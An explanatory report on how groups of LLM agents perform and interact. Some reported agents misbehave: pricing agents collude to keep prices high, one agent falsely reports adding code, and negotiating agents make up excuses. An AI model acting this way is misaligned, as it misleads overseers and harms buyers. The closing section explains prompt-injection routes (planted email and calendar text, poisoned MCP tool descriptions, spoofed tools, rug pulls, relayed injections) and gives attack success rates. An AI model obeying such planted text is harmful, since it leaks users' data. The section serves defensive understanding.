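If three independent agents are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote raises accuracy to 89.6%, which is the chance that all three are right (51.2%) plus the chance that exactly two are (38.4%). If all three always make the same errors, accuracy stays at 80%. If they behave as one agent on half of the questions and independently on the rest, it is 84.8%. Voting can also lower accuracy. Three independent agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

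Agents in a group often run on the same model and read the same sources, so they tend to share errors. For example, an outdated payment record would mislead every agent that relied on it. Voting also can't help when the model fails a task on every attempt, as GPT-5 did on about a third of the tasks in the MCPMark benchmark.

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) analyses results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 for 14 model-benchmark pairs. On average, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a vote among five attempts was right 74.7% of the time. If five agents were each right 67% of the time and made their errors independently, their vote would be right about 79.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because it uses averages, but we would expect such a shortfall if the agents shared some errors.

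### When agents talk to each other

In the same data, five agents that debated before settling on an answer were right 71.5% of the time. That is better than a single attempt but worse than the vote, which counted the five agents' answers from before the debate, so on average the discussion made the answers worse.

Part of the explanation is that when agents have the same evidence, their messages cannot contain more information about the right answer than that evidence does, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves. A debate may still help, because a model with limited ability can get more out of the evidence by working on it for longer, but making more separate attempts also uses extra computation.

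Discussion can also persuade an agent to give up a correct answer. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. Average accuracy p then changes by

(1 − p)a − pb

which is negative whenever p is greater than a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 80% fall to 78% after one round, even though each wrong agent is three times as likely to change its answer as each right one, because there are four times as many right agents. This model assumes that a and b stay the same however many peers agree, which is unlikely in a real discussion.

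*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples of how errors spread in different arrangements of agents. In one, peers criticised a correct minority view until it disappeared. In another, the later stages of a pipeline produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence.

### What gets lost between agents

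An orchestrator has to describe each part of the job in words, and the worker doesn't receive anything the description leaves out. Anthropic found that a short instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage" was too vague. One worker investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's research on current supply chains. Anthropic now has the orchestrator give each worker an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits.

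Information also gets lost when agents report back to a supervisor. In a run that Cemri and colleagues examined, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. According to the phone agent's documentation, the username was a phone number, but the agent reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor did not ask why, and the task failed after repeated attempts.

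Cemri and colleagues collected 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and used a language model, calibrated against human experts, to label what went wrong. They sorted 14 types of failure into three groups: system design (44.2%), misalignment between agents (32.3%) and checking the result (23.5%). Communication was a smaller problem than the group names suggest. The four most common types, which make up 53% of the failures, were repeating a step, acting against one's own reasoning, not knowing when to stop, and disobeying the task description. A single agent can make any of these mistakes. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, which require a second agent, account for less than 3%. The seven systems failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time, but these rates alone don't show that one agent would have done better.

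*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of agents with single agents on 652 programming tasks. Each task requires two features that can work together but usually involve changes to the same code. In a pair, each agent builds one feature in its own copy of the code and can message the other at any time. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. A single agent builds both features itself. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of single agents.

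The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicts between their edits but did not significantly raise their success rate. In one failed task, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use. In another, an agent promised to add a check at a particular place and later reported adding it, but the merged code did not contain it. Its partner could not see the first agent's copy of the code and had relied on the report. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand and attributed 42% to agents that ignored what their partner had clearly said it was doing, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication.

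CooperBench is designed to make coordination hard. A developer could avoid some of these failures by letting the agents see each other's changes or having them work in turn. The successful pairs suggest that sharing a plan early is a simpler remedy. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% otherwise.

### How the result depends on the task

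*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of group on six benchmarks, using nine models released in 2025. The groups were independent agents, an orchestrator with workers, peers, and a hybrid in which workers under an orchestrator could also contact each other. The table gives average success rates for three of the five arrangements. Some of these rates were calculated from percentage changes reported in the paper.

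| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator with workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Researching companies as a junior analyst would | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
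| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Peers did slightly better than one agent on BrowseComp-Plus (35%) and Workbench (66%). The independent agents' results don't measure voting, because Kim and colleagues joined the answers together without comparing them. The SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench figures are less certain, since each configuration ran on only 20 tasks.

Compared with a single agent, groups ranged from 80.8% better on Finance Agent to 70% worse on PlanCraft. A question about a merger splits easily into news, company filings and effects on operations, so three workers can each research one part. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. In the group, the orchestrator assigned one worker to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could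 already see, which left less of the budget for making the wall.

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. They call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but its statistical support is weaker than they suggest. In their statistical model, the term linking success to how well one agent does on the task passes their strictest test, but the term that makes extra agents less useful as one agent's success rate rises does not. The 45% figure is best treated as a reason to test a single agent first.

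Kim and colleagues report that errors grow 17.2-fold among independent agents but only 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. These factors use the tokens in each run to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, and do not count wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the factor is only about 1.1 to 1.3. The more useful result is that orchestrated groups omitted needed information less often than single agents did. Coordination failures, which a single agent cannot have, made up 1.8% of errors under an orchestrator and 12.4% in the hybrid.

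Larger groups have more to coordinate. In a small CooperBench experiment, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The two-agent result implies that each agent's part succeeded about 83% of the time, if the parts were independent. At that rate, four agents would have succeeded about 47% of the time. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when groups built applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of around eight. But total token use kept rising as groups grew, so eight is not necessarily the cheapest size, and it may not be the most accurate either.

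### Did the single agent get an equal budget?

A group makes more model calls than one agent, and extra calls can improve results without any cooperation. A fair test therefore has to let the single agent spend as much. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate attempts would use the same number of tokens as a debate among K agents over T rounds, if each agent reads its peers' latest answers:

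KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes itself. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the result is 10 + 10 = 20. The debate should have to beat a vote among 20 attempts, but researchers often compare it with a single attempt.

Whether a group does better than one agent often depends on what the group is compared with. *PACE* audits nine earlier studies and finds 123 comparisons in which a group beat a single attempt and the study also reported results for repeated attempts. In 53 of them, the group had no advantage over repeated attempts. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave a single agent and groups the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require linking several facts, and found that the single agent matched or beat the groups.

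| Study | Main result | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Group 90.2% better on an internal research test | Not equal |
| Kim and colleagues | From 80.8% better to 70% worse | Equal limits on iterations and reasoning tokens, but not on total tokens |
| Khatua and colleagues | Pair about half as successful | Up to 100 actions per agent, so a pair could take more in total |
| Tran and Kiela | One agent as good or better | Equal thinking tokens |

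Anthropic's comparison favours the group most. It tested Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 workers against Opus 4 working alone. Anthropic says its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, which suggests that a group uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says groups work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem.

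A group's ability to use more tokens is still a real advantage if one agent cannot use them, for example because its context window is full. In their theoretical argument, Tran and Kiela assume that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, and they predict that groups become competitive when it doesn't. A buyer may reasonably prefer a group that finds the answer at four times the cost to one agent that never finds it. But the fair comparison is with the best single agent that the same money can buy, including one that saves notes, starts again with a fresh context or runs on a stronger model. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

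The study by Kim and colleagues is closer to a fair test, though its efficiency figures imply that groups with an orchestrator used about three times as many tokens in total as one agent. The improvement on Finance Agent may come partly from these extra tokens. On PlanCraft, groups did worse even with more tokens, so the arrangement clearly didn't help. By the same reasoning, CooperBench is good evidence against pairs in its setting.

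### Which findings have newer tests

The importance of equal budgets has the best support. Tran and Kiela confirmed it in 2026, as did Sajjadi Mohammadabadi. But most of the models behind that conclusion are older. Tran and Kiela used Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and much of *PACE* is a reanalysis of earlier studies. Its new experiment, with one open-weight model, found that debate did not beat voting on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, when both used the same number of tokens.

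In the same experiment, agents received different pieces of the evidence, so talking should have helped. The debating agents did better than a vote with a smaller budget, but worse than random guessing among the four options. This model evidently failed to combine the evidence even when its agents had useful information to exchange.

Kim and colleagues report that the arrangements compared similarly on frontier models outside their original nine. The sizes of the other effects were measured on older models. Anthropic's 90.2% comes from Claude 4 models, the halved success rate in CooperBench from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the failure rates found by Cemri and colleagues mostly from GPT-4o and its contemporaries. Newer models may coordinate better, but they also do more on their own, which leaves a group less room to improve on a single agent.

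### Which jobs suit a group

A group of agents is most promising when the parts of a job are largely independent, the material exceeds one context window, and somebody can check the combined result. The review of 60 customers fits if each assessment depends only on that customer's own records. An orchestrator could give each of six workers ten customers and the same written criteria, then check that the report contains 60 names. A group may also be worth its cost if the manager needs the answer quickly.

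One agent works better than a group when each step depends on the last or when every part of the task changes the same thing. Chasing three overdue invoices takes one agent five passes, and dividing the work would add messages without saving much time. For a short question with one answer, extra money is usually better spent on several independent attempts and a vote than on a discussion between agents. Voting requires answers that software can compare, so it suits "Will this customer pay late?" better than writing a reminder letter.

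### Does the protocol make a difference?

None of these studies isolates the protocol's effect on how well a group performs. That would require changing only the protocol while keeping the model, tasks, arrangement and budget the same. Predoaia and colleagues came closest with their MCP and A2A versions of one system, but they gave no success rates. Khatua and colleagues compared agents with and without messages, which tests whether having a channel helps. Their channel was a purpose-built tool that used a database.

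There is some indirect evidence on whether shared protocols help. Cemri and colleagues point out that MCP and A2A standardise the format of messages, but the failures in their study occurred between agents in the same framework, which could already exchange plain language. The phone agent, for example, could have sent the missing fact about the username in any format. A shared protocol makes it easier to assemble a group, but each agent still has to work out what the others need to know.

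## What happens when agents working for different people deal with each other?

The accounts manager's firm needs a printer, and she tells her agent to buy a refurbished one for no more than $900. A dealer's agent has one for sale and must get at least $700. Any price between those limits leaves both sides better off than no sale, but a lower price helps the buyer at the dealer's expense. If both agents worked for the same principal, an orchestrator could ask them for their limits and set a price. Here nobody manages both agents, and each has a reason to keep its limit secret.

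### Why a good deal can fail

Suppose the dealer's agent makes one final offer, and knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $600 to $1,000. If it asks for a price p, its expected gain is

(p − 700) × (1000 − p)/400

The first part is the profit on a sale, and the second is the chance that the buyer accepts. The dealer's best price is $850, which the manager's agent would accept. If her limit were $800, her agent would have to refuse, even though any price from $700 to $800 would have suited both sides. At $850, the dealer loses half of the sales that could have benefited both sides.

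*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such failures come from the agents' incentives rather than from a lack of ability, so better models may not prevent them.

The dealer also knows more about the printer than the buyer does. The dealer's agent gains by not mentioning a worn part, so the buyer's agent can't take the dealer's word that a printer is in perfect condition, and may turn down a good machine. An independent inspection would help, but somebody has to pay for it.

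### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which dealings between agents can fail.

| Failure | What goes wrong | In the printer sale |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal act in incompatible ways | Both want delivery on 4 March, but one reads "04/03" as 3 April |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals miss a result that would be better for some and worse for none | The dealer's agent insists on $850, the buyer's agent on $750, and there is no sale |
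| Collusion | Agents cooperate at other people's expense when they should compete | Two dealers' agents keep their prices high |

To study miscoordination, the researchers ran a driving experiment with two versions of GPT-3.5. They trained one to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. Together, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while models without this training failed in 2 (5%). The experiment shows that two agents can block the road even when each follows a sensible rule. Because the researchers built the clash into the test, the rates don't measure how often real agents would disagree.

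One example of conflict is GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if they all do. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource going in only 54% of cases.

Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing algorithms in 2017, as an example of collusion. Margins rose by 9% at stations with competitors nearby, and by 28% where there were just two stations. These figures come from a 2020 working paper, a later version of which was published in 2024. The algorithms were not language models, but the example shows that the problem also occurs outside simulations.

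### Which offers do buyers' agents accept?

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a study led by Microsoft, simulated markets for restaurant meals and building contractors with language models on both sides. The larger version had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses. A customer's agent could search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase by

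utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets all the customer's requirements and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. An agent that ordered the right meal from a restaurant without the requested parking therefore had a fit of 0 and gained nothing for the money it spent.

When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility. Results were worse with a more realistic text search. Increasing the number of restaurants in the search results from 3 to 100 also lowered total utility, by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

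Every model also favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. The researchers report that this gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though the gap was smaller in some tests. When choosing contractors, for example, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. In such a market, a dealer might gain more from a faster agent than from a lower price. The buyer's harness could reduce the problem by blocking payment until several offers have arrived or a deadline has passed.

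Some businesses advertised with invented awards, fake reviews or false warnings about their rivals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid more to businesses that used fake awards or reviews. The researchers also planted instructions in the advertisements, a form of prompt injection. These results come from a simulated market where agents didn't learn from earlier purchases. In a real market, a buyer's agent might learn to avoid a dishonest dealer, and a dealer's agent might learn which claims work.

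### Do people get better terms from a stronger model?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents bought and sold real goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

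Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market to compare models. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, the company's smallest model.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
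| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 percentage points higher, but not statistically significant |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model improved prices by 12% to 13%. In one case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

The people who got worse terms mostly didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Participants saw their results from all four markets before they answered, whereas an ordinary customer would see only one and have even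 less chance of noticing.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of sellers who gave that instruction. The agents also made things up; for example, one blamed a late reply on being busy moving into a new home. A buyer's agent may therefore receive false statements even when the seller never intended to mislead anyone.

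This was a small trial among colleagues, with no professional sellers. It is good evidence that a stronger model can get better terms, but the size of the advantage could be very different in a commercial market.

### When sellers' agents set prices

Suppose two dealers each sell five printers a month for $900, and each printer costs them $600, so each dealer earns $1,500 a month. If one cuts its price to $850 and wins all ten customers, it earns $2,500 that month. But if the other then matches the new price, each earns $1,250 a month after that. After four months of matched prices, the first dealer has lost the extra $1,000 it gained. An agent that considers the long term may therefore leave the price at $900, even if the two dealers have never discussed prices.

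*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models behave this way. Two agents set prices for competing firms over many rounds, and after each round they learned both prices and how much their own firm had sold. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-term profit, but did not suggest cooperation or mention that its rival was also software. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

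The agents quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. The wording of their instructions made a large difference. When the prompt repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, the firms' profits came close to what a monopolist would have earned. When it instead mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices and profits were lower, though still above the competitive level.

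To find out why, the researchers went back to an earlier point in a run and replaced the agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Changing the reasoning and observing the effect gives stronger evidence than the agent's own explanation would. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* found a related pattern, in which agents selling several products divided the market between them.

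These simulations show that a firm could contribute to higher prices by giving its agent an instruction as ordinary as "focus on long-term profit", though they don't show that firms using such agents are colluding now. If buyers' agents also accept the first offer they receive, sellers have even less reason to compete on price.

### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network launched in late January 2026, lets AI agents post, comment and vote much as people do on Reddit. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) repeats the site's own count of more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. If that count is right, more than a million of the agents have never written a post.

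Nobody has established how much of the activity people directed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that no human users take part in the interactions, but the site's design does not guarantee this. Agents register with an API key, a code that identifies their software, and linking the account to a human operator is optional. A post sent with a key could come from an agent acting on its own, an agent told what to write, or a person. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public records alone are not enough to determine the balance between human prompting and agent autonomy.

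The security company Wiz reported that a Moltbook database had exposed millions of API keys. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites Wiz as calling Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control", and also cites a March 2026 Reuters report that Meta had acquired the site.

*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook accounts and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of their communities, but engaged in little real dialogue. It is unclear whether agents or people were behind this behaviour, so Moltbook is poor evidence of what agents do when people leave them alone.

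### How a signed mandate records what the buyer allowed

Before the dealer hands over the printer, it needs to know that the manager authorised the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is designed to provide evidence of that authorisation. Google later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the alliance's announcement to 28 April.

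AP2 uses signed digital records called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the payment what the agent may spend. If the manager is present, she can approve the final order herself. Otherwise she signs "open" mandates, which set limits in advance.

This simplified open Checkout Mandate follows the format in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*:

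```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
      "allowed": [
        { "name": "Northside Office", "website": "https://northside.example" }
      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "items": [
        {
          "id": "printer-choices",
          "acceptable_items": [
            { "id": "LP-200", "title": "Refurbished laser printer" },
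            { "id": "LP-250", "title": "Refurbished colour printer" }
          ],
          "quantity": 1
        }
      ]
    }
  ],
  "iat": 1777342357,
  "exp": 1777345957
}
```

This mandate allows the agent to buy one of two printers from one dealer. The last two fields give its creation and expiry times in seconds, which are an hour apart. A real mandate also contains the agent's public key, which prevents other agents from using it. The $900 limit belongs in the Payment Mandate, so the agent doesn't have to show the dealer the limit while they bargain.

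The purchase then proceeds in five steps:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. A trusted screen shows them to the manager, who confirms her identity and signs them.
2. The agent agrees on an order with the dealer, and the dealer signs the details.
3. The agent uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for this exact order.
4. The company that holds the manager's payment details checks the open and closed Payment Mandates. If the payment is within her limits, it issues a payment token.
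5. The dealer checks the order against the Checkout Mandates, its payment processor checks the payment, and both issue signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it requires conventional software, not a language model, to run the trusted screen and make these checks. It also forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate unless the earlier attempt was rejected. A faulty agent could break that rule, so the companies that check mandates need their own protection against reuse.

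Older descriptions of AP2, such as PayPal's, use the names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate, which version 0.2 has replaced.

### Disputes a mandate cannot settle

If the agent orders two printers or uses another dealer, the signed limits show that it went beyond its authority. Other disputes need different evidence or someone to make a judgement:

- **The manager wanted a colour printer, but the agent bought the other one.** The mandate shows that she approved both models. It can't show whether she understood the list that her agent had drafted.
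- **The agent paid $890 when the dealer would have accepted $700.** The price was within her limit, so the payment passes every check.
- **The printer arrives with a worn part, or never arrives.** The receipts record the order and the payment, but not the machine's condition or its delivery.
- **Everyone agrees on what happened, but not on who should bear the loss.** AP2 provides evidence for disputes but leaves the process for resolving them outside its specification. Contracts, payment networks' rules and the law of liability have to settle the question.

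The specification also doesn't cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another. If the manager's agent hired a specialist buying agent, the firm would need another way to prove that the second agent had her permission.

### What a shared message format adds

A shared format makes it easier for the buyer's agent to contact ten dealers and ask each about the printer's age, condition and warranty. It can also prevent some coordination failures, for example by requiring every agent to write dates the same way. A signed order makes it harder for either side to deny what they agreed to.

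A dealer's agent can put a false claim in a correctly formatted message. To judge the claim, the buyer needs an inspection, a warranty or the dealer's record with earlier customers. That record is useful only if the dealer cannot escape a bad one by registering a new agent. If the dealer breaks a promise, the buyer needs an enforceable contract.

Collusion is a different problem because it can harm people who are not part of the conversation. The pricing agents in the experiment by Fish and colleagues kept prices high without exchanging messages, so a regulator would have had to examine the agents' prices and instructions to detect it.

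## How can hostile content or a hostile server misdirect an agent?

A dishonest dealer can lie to the manager's agent, but the agent still works for her. An attacker may instead try to give the agent new instructions. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker puts text in an email, a web page or a tool result and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't have to break into the firm's computers to do this.

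### Why a model follows the wrong text

Suppose the accounts manager asks for a summary of a customer's email, and the email contains a request for AI assistants to send back the firm's customer list. The harness builds one prompt from its standing instructions, the manager's request and the email. It marks where each part begins, but the model receives everything, including the marks, as one sequence of tokens. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by their source.

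Willison, a software developer, named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. A model must read an email as language to summarise it, and the same ability lets it follow a request in the email.

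Developers train models to prioritize the principal's instructions, which makes them less likely to obey planted text but doesn't guarantee that they won't. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim.

### The lethal trifecta

An agent can leak data if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

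Suppose the manager's agent has a calendar tool that reads her appointments, including invitations from strangers, and an email tool that can only send. A stranger sends an invitation with instructions hidden in its description.

| Connected tools | Private data | Untrusted content | A way out | What the invitation can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar only | Yes | Yes | No | Distort the agent's summary of her day |
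| Email only | No | No | Yes | Nothing, because the agent never reads it |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Make the agent email her appointments to the stranger |

Both tools work as intended, and each could pass a security review. The danger comes from connecting them to the same agent, which is why Willison criticises MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources. A single server can also supply all three parts. In 2025, GitHub's MCP server could read private code, read public issues that anyone can write, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

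A route for leaking data may be hard to spot. If the agent's chat window loads images from the web, the address in an image request can carry private data, so even the calendar-only agent could leak.

The trifecta describes data theft, but other attacks don't require all three parts. An agent that reads outside email and can change a supplier's bank details could send a payment to a thief without revealing anything private. A firm that removes one part of the trifecta still has to consider what its agent can change.

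Willison lists successful attacks on more than a dozen products since 2023, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. Researchers reported many of these, and vendors fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. The reports show that the attacks work, but not how often criminals use them.

### What servers and other agents add

The host puts every tool's description into the model's prompt, so instructions in a description can affect the model even if it never calls that tool. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description led the client to expose the user's messages without asking. MCP is designed so that one server should not see into another,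 but the model reads the descriptions from both.

A malicious server can also copy the name of another server's tool. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, built a test in which a genuine payment provider and an attacker each offered a payment-authorisation tool with the same name. If the host chooses by name and description, it can send the request to the attacker. Adding the server's name to each tool prevents accidental mix-ups, but the model may still choose the attacker's tool if its description seems to fit better.

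Some servers become hostile only after the user has approved them. The malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use. Anbiaee and colleagues call such a change a rug pull. A host can keep a copy of the approved descriptions and ask the user to approve them again if they change. But a remote server can change its code without changing its description, and the host cannot see that code.

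An A2A client has a similar problem with Agent Cards. The planning agent's model reads the listed skills before it delegates a task, so a false card can attract tasks or contain instructions aimed at the model. A signature doesn't help if the provider is hostile, because the provider can sign the false card.

Hostile instructions can also arrive through an honest agent. Suppose the route agent reads a hostile web page about roadworks and copies a planted instruction into its notes. The planning agent, which never visited the page, treats the notes as a supplier's answer. The NSA warns that agents may take such output as a command and pass it on. Under opaque execution, the planning agent cannot trace the instruction to its source. The attack also gains access to more tools, because the planning agent can read the manager's calendar and the route agent cannot.

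### What studies of the protocols found

In February 2026, Anbiaee and colleagues compared MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora, which lets agents negotiate how to communicate. They rated 12 weaknesses in each protocol by likelihood and impact, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), then multiplied the two ratings and counted a product of 6 or 9 as high risk. In the phase when agents are running, MCP and Agora had a high overall risk and A2A had a moderate one, partly because its access tokens limit how far an attack can spread. ANP had mixed results, with strong proof of identity but gaps in the software built on top of it.

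These ratings are expert judgements based on the protocols' documents, since there was little incident data. They are more useful as a checklist than as a measure of danger. The study describes A2A's Agent Cards as unsigned, although the protocol lets providers sign them.

In March, Zheng and Zhang (2026) used a more formal method in *AgentRFC*. They extracted rules from the specifications of five protocols and turned them into mathematical models. Software then searched each model for a sequence of steps that would break one of 11 security principles. Of the 55 combinations of protocol and principle, 33 failed. Zheng and Zhang also ran 42 tests on real software, including the protocols' own development kits.

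Not all 33 failures are exploitable flaws. Some break a protocol's own rules. For example, Zheng and Zhang report that MCP required servers to sanitise tool outputs, but its reference SDK did not do so. Other failures break principles that the researchers chose themselves. For example, A2A had no rule against an agent passing on more authority than it received. The paper is preliminary and withholds many details until developers can respond. Zhang works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products.

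In five models of systems that join protocols together, 20 of 21 security checks failed. In one model, a program passed MCP tool results into A2A tasks, and an instruction planted in a tool result led to delegation beyond the scope the user had granted. The models contained only two or three agents and allowed the attacker's injection to succeed, so they show damage that the protocols do not prevent, but not how often it would happen.

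The NSA's May 2026 guidance says that MCP spread faster than its security model developed and that many implementations have no authentication, though it gives no count. It also describes an ordinary software flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, that let attackers run their own code until version 0.14.1 fixed it. The agency advises organisations to choose maintained servers, run them locally where possible, and keep an internal register of approved ones.

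MCP's July 2026 version removed protocol sessions, so the NSA's warnings about stolen session IDs now apply mainly to older software. The NSA's warning about servers that change after approval still applies, because the host decides whether to ask the user to approve them again.

### How often attacks succeed

Developers now publish success rates for prompt injection, many of them from tests by Gray Swan, a security company. According to TechFeed, Gray Swan, Anthropic and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States built a benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating programs on a screen. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for this benchmark from Anthropic's July system card, a report that accompanies a new model.

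More recent results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose latest model reports date from November 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's injection figures and notes that Gray Swan funds the public tests itself. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a result from OpenAI's own tests in October.

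| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's system card | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's system card | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's system card | 15 | 20.0% |
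| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests | Not stated | 2.87% |

For tests with 15 attempts, the last column gives the chance that at least one succeeds. Rates from different tests can't be used to rank the models, because the attacks and scenarios may differ. But within Gray Swan's tracker, the gap between the Gemini models and Nemotron is too wide to dismiss. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones.

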